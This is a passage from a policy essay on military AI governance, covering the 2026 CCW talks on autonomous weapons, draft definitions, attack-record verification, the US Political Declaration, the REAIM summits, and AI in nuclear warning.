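The United States lost 13 service members in 38 days of major combat operations against Iran, by Cooper's count, but this doesn't show that autonomous weapons kept its losses low. A country with far superior air power can achieve that without them. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, long before Maven existed, and had no combat deaths. In the Iran war, Central Command used a new type of one-way attack drone for the first time, at roughly a tenth of the usual cost for a comparable effect, but Cooper doesn't say that these drones chose their own targets. Maven helped speed up planning, but it didn't replace the pilots.

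Ukraine fits this argument less well. Russia invaded in 2022 with a largely conventional army and has kept fighting despite enormous losses, so fear of casualties was evidently a weak restraint on its government. Drones have helped Ukraine, the smaller country, hold its lines despite a shortage of infantry. If drones make invasion harder, they could prevent some wars. Israel went to war in Gaza after an attack that killed about 1,200 people, and would almost certainly have done so without Lavender.

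None of this refutes Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose argument is mostly about weapons that armies are only beginning to field. Three wars that happened can't show how often leaders would have held back if they had needed to risk more soldiers. A fair test would compare similar crises in which leaders did and didn't have such weapons, but there have been too few of those crises. For now the argument is plausible, mainly because low casualties already seem to make air campaigns easier for governments to justify at home.

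The usual reply is that precise weapons reduce harm. Albergotti compares them to self-driving cars, which cause some terrible accidents but may still be safer than human drivers overall. He also concedes that automation allows more strikes. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike but led an army to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Weapons that seem humane may also lead a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided, and the reply doesn't address this part of the argument.

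Precision can also mean either hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one. Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to hit the vehicle its operator marked, which spares whatever a stray drone would have hit, but it doesn't make the operator more likely to mark the right vehicle. The missiles in Minab probably hit the building they were aimed at, so better guidance probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

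An army with better targeting won't necessarily use it to spare civilians. Abraham's sources said the Israeli military preferred unguided bombs for the junior militants on Lavender's list because it didn't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people.

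## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after an all-night session in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

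### How one state can stop the rest

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal.

The veto lets a state stop the other 127 parties from adopting a new protocol in that forum. The state could keep its own weapons legal by declining to join the protocol, but a protocol backed by most governments could still make those weapons look illegitimate.

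The consensus rule doesn't always prevent agreement. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army used them widely. But according to the Guardian, the CCW has passed no new law regulating a weapon in the 30 years since. It did add a protocol in 2003, but that deals with clearing up unexploded munitions. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up than autonomous drones, because few generals thought they needed the lasers.

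Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, after which the parties set up the formal expert group. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by 2026. Leaving the instrument's nature open let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same text.

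The group met formally for 30 days during its three-year mandate. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate from this draft. By August 2026 the number was 66, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. That was just over half of the parties, but the CCW does not decide by majority vote.

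### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Support has grown for what Bruun and colleagues call a two-tiered structure. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with the laws of war, and the second would limit how armies use all others. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) gives a detailed version of both tiers.

Its first tier prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would also refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures.

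The ban adds less than it seems to, because the laws of war already forbid the use of such weapons. Few weapons would be unlawful everywhere. A drone that sometimes mistakes ambulances for tanks might be illegal to use in a city but legal in an empty desert, so its owner could argue that the ban on possession didn't apply. The clause about anticipating effects is more demanding because it depends on the circumstances of each use, but it sets no threshold. If testers have never flown the drone in snow, the draft leaves its owner to decide whether its behavior in snow can be anticipated.

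The second tier would do more to change practice. Under it, commanders should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and either people should be able to switch it off in time or it should be able to disable itself. The tank-hunting drone that the Pentagon's directive might permit in an empty desert could probably meet most of these requirements. The draft doesn't include a ban on weapons that target people, which is one of the campaign's main demands.

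The group removed some of the detail in its last session. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and delegates discussed it at a preparatory meeting the following week, for which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France said the report lacked provisions on legal reviews of modified weapons, on systems that alter their own mission parameters, and on the technical characteristics of tests.

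Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the United States called it a "significant accomplishment". Both could welcome the report because it did not commit any state to a treaty.

### Which weapons count

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Small changes to this description would bring whole classes of weapon under the rules or exempt them.

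China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to remove it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how an army uses it, and because the word might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The compromise, based on a suggestion by the International Committee of the Red Cross, kept the word but specified that a weapon still counts if an army can use it without killing anyone. At the last session, Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the definition, according to a United Nations transcript.

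States had a separate argument over the word "identify" in the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that perform all three tasks, because a broader one might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the rules too much. In September 2025 the Red Cross offered new wording on these functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*), but "identify" was in the draft again by December.

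Suppose analysts identify a column of trucks as hostile, and a drone then chooses which truck to hit. If the rule covers weapons that "select and engage" targets, it covers this drone. If the rule covers only weapons that also identify their targets, the drone's owner can argue that it doesn't apply, because the analysts identified the trucks.

On 4 September, before the group adopted the definition, the chair explained for the record how to read it. According to another United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that a weapon still counts if people give it only a category of targets to look for. He contrasted such a category with a "specific group of targets", such as one formation that the people planning the attack have identified themselves. This distinction resembles the exemption in the Pentagon's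 directive for weapons that attack a "specific target group", and it leaves the same uncertainty about what happens when the formation scatters.

The effects on particular weapons are roughly as follows.

| Weapon | Disputed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drone built to destroy unstaffed radar stations | "Lethal" | Counts if it is capable of killing; might not count if killing must be its purpose |
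| Missile that homes in on the hottest object in an area | "Identify" | Might count under "select and engage"; less likely to count if it must also identify the object |
| Drone that normally waits for its operator but has an autonomous mode | "Is capable of" | Counts, even if its owner never uses that mode |
| Drone sent to attack one tank formation that scouts have found | "Specific group of targets" | Probably doesn't count |
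| Drone sent to find any tank of a certain model | "Specific group of targets" | Counts |

A narrow definition can also leave a strict ban covering almost no weapons. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics. Two of these were that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn and expand its abilities by itself. If the ban covered only weapons with all five characteristics, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

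The test of capability is broader but hard to apply from outside, because a drone with a hidden autonomous mode counts as an autonomous weapon even if it is otherwise identical to one that doesn't. It is also unclear whether a drone should count if its owner could add the mode overnight with an update.

### Judgement, control or both

Some states argued that the laws of war require "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues understand as constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Under that standard, the drone searching the desert would probably be unlawful because nobody assesses each attack. Others said the human involvement required depends on the circumstances. The chair tried to satisfy both groups with the draft wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

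States then disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross thought existing law implicitly requires such judgement and control. If they are right, an army that sends out drones without that judgement and control is already breaking the law, even without a new treaty. The United States considered the phrase useful guidance on how to obey the law. On that view, an army might comply by other means, such as keeping its drones far from civilians.

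Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". After the session, the American delegate praised the report's paragraphs on "control and human judgment". In that wording, "human" applies only to "judgment", so a state could argue that software may exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control.

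Even so, existing practice gave the American view some support. Officers have long used weapons, such as homing torpedoes, that they cannot steer or recall after launch, and they exercise judgement by choosing when and where to fire. A rule that required control until impact would forbid many of these weapons too. Weapons that search for longer and over a wider area are harder cases, because the officer cannot reliably judge at launch what they will find. The December draft dealt with this by limiting time, area and number of attacks, but it gave no figures.

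### The majority and the major powers

The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons show how far the major powers are from the majority, and that the United States has changed its position. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against. The resolution set up two days of talks in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended.

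A year later the majority was almost the same size, at 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, but it no longer included the United States, the state with the largest military budget. The United States voted against the resolution, as did Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. China abstained. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration in Washington, worsening relations between states and objections to the wording are likely reasons. The 2025 resolution also asked for less than the previous one. It called on CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations" but set up no further meetings.

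At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States wanted work to continue for several more years, with more meeting days and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons. A mandate of several years would allow time for careful drafting, but it would also give armies time to buy large numbers of the weapons under discussion.

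Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a "forum for discussions" and called discussing the issue elsewhere counterproductive. China welcomed the report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not say that the mandate should lead to a treaty. India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

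European governments were divided over how hard to push for negotiations. Austria said another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France would have accepted negotiations but would settle for a mandate everyone could support, and the United Kingdom gave priority to preserving the consensus. Outside Europe, Panama proposed cutting the group to five days of meetings if it was only going to repeat itself. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against leaving the CCW.

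### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, which held up the first day. The most ambitious group (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding treaty within a year, but a proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had wider support. The legal news service Jurist reports that by midweek Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. It also reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.

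*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, gives the fullest account of the final days. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. On Friday the majority began making concessions. The proposal for a binding protocol became one for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", close to the mixture that Switzerland had said it could accept.

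At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

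Under the final wording, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties must then decide, again by consensus, so any of them can block the group's text and, later, its legal force.

Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The Swiss view has some merit, because the new mandate calls for an instrument, whereas the old one called only for elements of one. But the new mandate doesn't require the instrument to prohibit or restrict anything, so a collection of good practices with no legal force would satisfy it.

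### Checking who decided to attack

Even a binding protocol would need a way to show whether states were following it. The December draft left this to each state and provided for no outside inspections. Governments would review the legality of new weapons, test them, train their crews, and investigate incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". They could also choose to exchange information about their legal reviews.

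The September report doesn't appear to have changed this. When presenting it, the chair described measures on risk and accountability but no outside inspection. According to the transcript, France listed "verification measures" among the report's contents, but it may have meant the national reviews and tests. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said that states should not have to share source code or training data. An agreement without outside inspection would not be unusual. Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight.

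Inspecting the weapons themselves would achieve little, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one after the inspectors leave. The missing provision on modified weapons is therefore important, because without it states have not even agreed on when they should review their own updates.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed keeping evidence of the decision to attack. For each attack, the army would save what the operator saw, the order to attack, who gave it and when. A computer would turn this record into a cryptographic hash, the kind of short fingerprint that inspectors could also use to detect altered software. The army would keep the record secret and give only the hash to a treaty organisation, which could not learn anything about the attack from the hash.

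Suppose a drone hits a market at 14:02 on 3 May, and the army that owns it says an operator chose the target. The treaty organisation asks for the record of the strike and recomputes its hash. If the army has changed a single frame of video or one digit of the time, the new hash won't match the one it deposited in May. The army therefore can't add an operator's decision to the record weeks later without being detected.

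The army could still invent an approval on the day, and software that chose the market by itself could also write a false one into the record. The hash would match in either case, because it proves only that nobody has changed the record since the army deposited it, not that the record was true to begin with.

Other evidence could make fabrication riskier. Each operator could carry a card that signs orders electronically, though a commander could leave the cards plugged in to sign orders without the operators. If the other side's radio receivers detected no signal to the drone in the minutes before the attack, that would cast doubt on a claim that someone was watching live video. This check wouldn't work for a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and an enemy has reasons to lie about what its receivers detected.

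An army could also leave attacks out of its records. Suppose it makes 1,000 drone attacks in a month, 20 of them without an operator, and cannot produce convincing records for those 20. If inspectors know about all 1,000 and ask for the records of 50 chosen at random, they have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 20. In a real war, inspectors would not have a complete list. They would mostly hear about attacks that killed civilians, and might first have to establish whose drone was responsible.

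The records would also give away military information. The video could show an enemy how well the drone's camera sees through smoke or camouflage, and which decoys fool its crew. Even the number of hashes would show how busy a unit had been, unless the army combined each day's records into a single hash. Releasing video only after a year or two would protect more secrets, but victims would have to wait. The transparency–security trade-off applies here too, although the army would be handing over evidence about a single attack instead of opening the weapon's software.

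For some of the December draft's limits, the records would be more useful than inspecting the drone. The records could include the area, time and target types that an officer set before launch. If the officer confined the drone to an empty valley and it struck a village four kilometres outside it, inspectors could establish the violation without reading any code. They could also see if an operator had approved a target in three seconds. Outsiders lack this kind of evidence about Israel's use of Lavender.

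Jamming would leave gaps in the records of drone attacks. If an operator marks a truck as a target and then loses the radio link, the control station can record that choice but not what the drone did next, and the impact will probably destroy any recorder on board. The records could still show that an army routinely attacked without operators, but they would settle far fewer disputes about a single drone.

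### Staying in Geneva or leaving

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty now have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in 1997, completing their own treaty a year after CCW parties could agree only to tighten restrictions on the weapons.

Tefera and colleagues describe how another coalition left the CCW's stalled talks on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. The coalition began in 2007 by committing to a shared goal and a two-year deadline. It allowed votes, so no state had a veto, and gave campaign groups a place in the talks. More than 100 states have joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

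There is some evidence that these treaties influenced states that hadn't joined them. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States is known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing in part the political difficulty of getting sales approved. Tefera and colleagues argue that the cluster-munition treaty did real harm to users' reputations, though they don't measure that harm.

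It is hard to know how much of the restraint came from the treaties. The United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the ban, and it fought most of its later wars against enemies it could defeat without them. The restraint was weakest when armies felt they most needed the weapons. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states then decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The treaties probably made these weapons less attractive mainly to governments that thought they could manage without them.

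Autonomous drones are more like the second case. Ukraine and Russia want them because jamming defeats other drones, and the United States is building a new military command around them. Landmines and cluster munitions leave evidence that a journalist can photograph, such as an unexploded bomblet in a field. The wreckage of an autonomous drone may look just like that of a remotely piloted one, so a government that ignored the treaty could often deny having done so. Public disapproval would then have less effect than it had on landmines.

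The argument for staying in the CCW is that only it brings the main military powers into the same negotiation. South Korea, India and Japan all made versions of this argument in September. But those powers' participation is useful only if it changes what they do, and so far they have used it mainly to remove restrictions from the text. If the instrument that emerges in 2028 is voluntary and vague, its supporters will have spent two years obtaining signatures from states that promised very little.

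An outside treaty could at least bind its members, including countries with large arms industries if they joined. It could also affect their allies, since a member might refuse to build certain weapons jointly with the United States or to let American forces operate them from its territory. Countries near Russia would probably hesitate to join, because they could be bound by limits that Russia hadn't accepted.

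Treaty supporters don't have to choose between Geneva and another forum yet. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, so its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise keep improving the text in Geneva until 2028, then take it to another forum if a state blocks it. Russia's objection to discussing the issue elsewhere suggests that it takes this possibility seriously. The threat to move the text would be more convincing if supporters set a deadline now and began drafting the parts missing from the Geneva text.

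Records of attacks would be a good place to start, because a coalition could adopt them without Russian or American consent. The US Senate committee's defence bill would already require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets, although the records would be for American officials, not a treaty organisation. Coalition members could first test the system in exercises, where a leaked video would do less harm, and see how easily their own programmers could forge an approval.

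## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Geneva talks cover autonomous weapons, but not the targeting software that Israel and the United States used in Gaza and Iran. Governments have dealt with that software and most other military AI through voluntary principles. The United States launched one set in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, and the summits have produced three more. By early 2026 the United States had stopped promoting its own principles, and it declined to sign the latest summit document.

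### What the Declaration asks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures. Under the declaration, states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure they use military AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. Developers should document their methods and data so that defence staff can audit them. Testers should check each system throughout its life for the uses defined in advance, and operators should learn its limits and the danger of automation bias. Armed forces should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

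Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the US Political Declaration, and Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser, write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the declaration covers far more than weapons, including payroll systems and software that helps choose officers for promotion. The declaration creates no legal obligations. Its measure on auditing concerns a state's own defence staff and includes no commitment to show anything to outsiders.

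Country A could therefore apply all ten measures to its armed drone, and country B would learn only that A had endorsed the Declaration. The measures cover technical assurance but not treaty verification. The closest thing to a reporting duty is a promise to "release appropriate information" about implementation, with no deadline or format.

Six of the Declaration's ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". This loose wording lets one text cover both a payroll program and a missile, but it also makes a breach hard to identify. For example, an operator can't call off a drone with terminal guidance once its radio link fails. A state that uses such drones could still argue that having a person mark the target beforehand was an appropriate safeguard.

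By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists Britain, Japan, Australia and Libya among them. China and Russia did not join. In March 2024, the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

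Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this work stopped after the change of administration in 2025. The Declaration still stands, and the United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but the US government no longer organises meetings about it.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The three REAIM documents became more specific over time, and the last one attracted fewer signatures.

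| Summit | Document | Content | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | General support for responsible use | 57 states, including the United States and China | Israel; Russia was not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 20 actions, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons | More than 60 states, including the United States | China |
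| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Steps on testing, purchasing, legal review and record-keeping | 35 states at the summit, 45 by July | United States, China, Russia, Israel |

The first document, the *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, was easy to sign. It underlined the need to put responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* notes that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia agreed to it. TechSpot reports that Israel attended the summit but didn't sign.

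Fortune (2024) reported that the Seoul text called for "human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Just Security says China objected mainly to this clause. The 2026 Spanish document has no nuclear clause, but China didn't sign that either, so it must have had other reasons by then.

An expert commission that grew out of the Hague summit wanted the Spanish meeting to agree to more than it did. Volpi Hiebert reports that the commission's September 2025 study, *Responsible by Design*, recommended never letting AI authorise a nuclear strike and setting up a permanent dialogue on military AI. The Spanish document takes note of the study and uses its title as a principle, but includes neither recommendation.

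Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) is voluntary, but it is more practical than the earlier texts. It invites states to write testing requirements into their purchasing rules and to limit each system to the uses for which testers have validated it. States should keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. The document also encourages them to share their methods of legal review and to consider visits to each other's facilities.

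Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, blame the wider breakdown in relations, especially between the United States and Europe. A government unsure of its standing with Washington may avoid signing a text that Washington could oppose. The text's greater detail may also have put some states off, and the number of signatures is consistent with both explanations.

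*A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers, so the drop was smaller than it first looked. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing from the list, although all four had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI two months before the summit. All four border Russia, as do Finland and Norway, which signed.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said countries were in a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. They want responsible use but fear falling behind their rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other side does. A promise to show test results to a rival fits this description, because a state that keeps the promise gives away information and may get nothing back.

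An army has its own reason to train operators well, whatever its rival does, because badly trained operators are more likely to hit its own troops. The incentives for testing are more mixed. Every army wants weapons that work, but one that expects a war soon may accept more errors to get a weapon six months earlier. A careful army has its own reasons to take most of the REAIM steps, so they are fairly easy to promise but give a rival little reassurance.

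### The United Nations track

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution asking the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons that year. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Guterres published the results in June 2025 and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

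Resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted that December, did much less than that. It arranged three days of informal talks and reaffirmed that international law applies to military AI systems from design to retirement. The United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the new US objection that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Washington was objecting to where the talks might lead. The three days of talks could not decide anything themselves, but Guterres had openly called for something more permanent.

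The United States did not attend the talks in June 2026, where participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Klare reports that they agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to work out possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. It is not yet clear what the Assembly decided.

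*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, identifies an opportunity to bring the overlapping discussions into a single forum, but expects the great powers to be reluctant. The November decision on autonomous weapons could make this harder. In a preview of the Spanish summit, Just Security predicted that if the Geneva group didn't get a full negotiating mandate, many states would want to pursue a treaty through the General Assembly and would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process for the rest of military AI. The group didn't get that mandate, so targeting software may have to wait until states decide how to handle autonomous weapons.

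### Looking for the principles in national rules

To show that a voluntary principle changed a state's practice, a researcher would need to find a rule that the state adopted after endorsing the principle, and evidence that the endorsement was one reason for it. In the American case, existing practice mostly shaped the principles. Steene and Jenks illustrate the Declaration's measure on senior oversight with the reviews in Directive 3000.09, and trace its measure on bias to the Pentagon's own ethical principles. The reviews and the ethical principles were both years older than the Declaration, so the Pentagon could endorse the two measures without changing anything.

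The Declaration has also done little to restrain the Pentagon since. It asks states to consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, but Hegseth cut the office that worked on this. Just Security notes that his January 2026 strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The senior reviews of autonomous weapons continue because the directive requires them. If the Pentagon removed them from the directive, the Declaration's request for "appropriate" oversight would probably not lead it to restore them.

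France endorsed the Declaration and signed the Spanish document. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026), a student project for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examines French policy. The defence AI agency France created in 2024 carries out a strategy the government presented in 2019. The government plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030, and the French company Mistral AI has agreed to supply models under the agency's oversight.

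The study doesn't connect any of this to the Declaration or REAIM. It warns that armed forces may rely too heavily on AI advice, especially where standards for auditing and testing are unclear. A short study could easily have missed a French testing rule, and the ministry may have unpublished rules. But endorsing states promised to release this kind of information.

Legal reviews are also poor evidence of the Declaration's influence, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties, including France, to check whether new weapons are lawful. French lawyers who review an autonomous drone may simply be following the protocol. It would be better evidence if a state began reviewing software such as Maven after 2023, because the Declaration explicitly covers software that only recommends targets, while the protocol applies to it less clearly.

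The wording is the clearest sign that the Declaration draws on earlier US and NATO principles. The Pentagon's 2020 principles commit it to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". NATO's principles call for "proactive steps" to do the same, and the Declaration asks states to take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". Within about three years, dozens of governments had adopted a version of the Pentagon's phrase as policy. This shows that written standards can spread through allies, but it isn't evidence that anyone's software became less biased.

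### Whether to keep going

Supporters of the principles see them as a way for armed forces to learn from each other. The agenda of the two-day 2024 meeting on the Declaration drew heavily on Pentagon practice, including an online toolkit for officials, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Horowitz and Kahn argue that armed forces mainly want to know how to use AI safely and effectively, and that REAIM connects them with diplomats, who tend to focus on restrictions. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to keep the summits going and take over some of the training that the United States has dropped.

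Purchasing could spread the principles further. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, expects most states to buy advanced military AI instead of building it. Buyers should ask who can update the software remotely, which country's laws bind the supplier, and whether they may audit the system. A small country may struggle to get answers alone. Suppose preparing test records and arranging audits would cost a supplier $5 million. The supplier might refuse to do this for a single $20 million order, since it would cost a quarter of the order's value. If ten countries with orders of that size made the same request, the cost would be only 2.5% of the orders' combined value.

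Companies in countries that haven't signed might also agree, because they want foreign customers. An American firm could give its test records to a Dutch buyer without a change in US policy, if export rules allowed it. The approach would fail if only one company sold what the buyers needed and the company knew this.

Critics reply that nobody checks whether states keep these promises and that the strongest military powers are absent. Volpi Hiebert, who still wants middle powers to continue, compares advocating such safeguards to "screaming into the void". The absence of the United States and China has little effect on whether Spain trains its operators well, but a code among middle powers can't do much to reduce the risk that American and Chinese forces will misread each other.

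The lack of reporting is a problem for the supporters too, because without reports they can't show that their approach works. The 45 states could easily fix part of this by each publishing the name of its focal point and the purchasing rule that requires testing. Neither would help an enemy fool a weapon. If most of the states had nothing to publish by the next summit, it would be hard to argue that the principles were changing what their armed forces do.

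## AI in nuclear warning and command

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he expected the Americans to start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the exhaust of rising missiles.

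Petrov later said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war.

AI could now help with nuclear warning, advise leaders on how to respond, help carry their orders to the forces, and find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. This tracking mostly falls outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but it may frighten a rival more than the other uses, especially if it works well.

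### What an alarm is worth

According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could improve how they process, verify and present the data. Software trained on years of satellite images might learn to recognize sunlit clouds from each orbit, and could check satellite data against radar within seconds. Leaders would get fewer false alarms and a little more time to think, which would make a crisis safer.

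An invented example shows how much doubt would remain. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000, the system would always detect one, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10. When an alarm sounds,

chance that it is real = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.1%.

If engineers then use AI to cut the chance of a false alarm a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance that an alarm is real rises to 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9%. It is still low because a real attack is only a tenth as likely as a false alarm, even with the new system.

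Officers may come to trust the new system's alarms far more than they should, given that ten out of 11 would be false. An officer who worked with the old system for 30 years would see about three false alarms and learn to doubt it. With the new one, the same officer would have a 97% chance of never seeing a false alarm, so it would be natural to believe an alarm if one came.

The improvement is still worth having unless leaders' trust in the system grows faster than its accuracy. If leaders would launch on one in 200 of the old system's alarms, they would launch by mistake about once in 2,000 years. They would have to launch on half of the new system's alarms for the risk to be as high. That would be a huge change in behaviour, but it could happen if military plans called for a quick response and the software had never been wrong.

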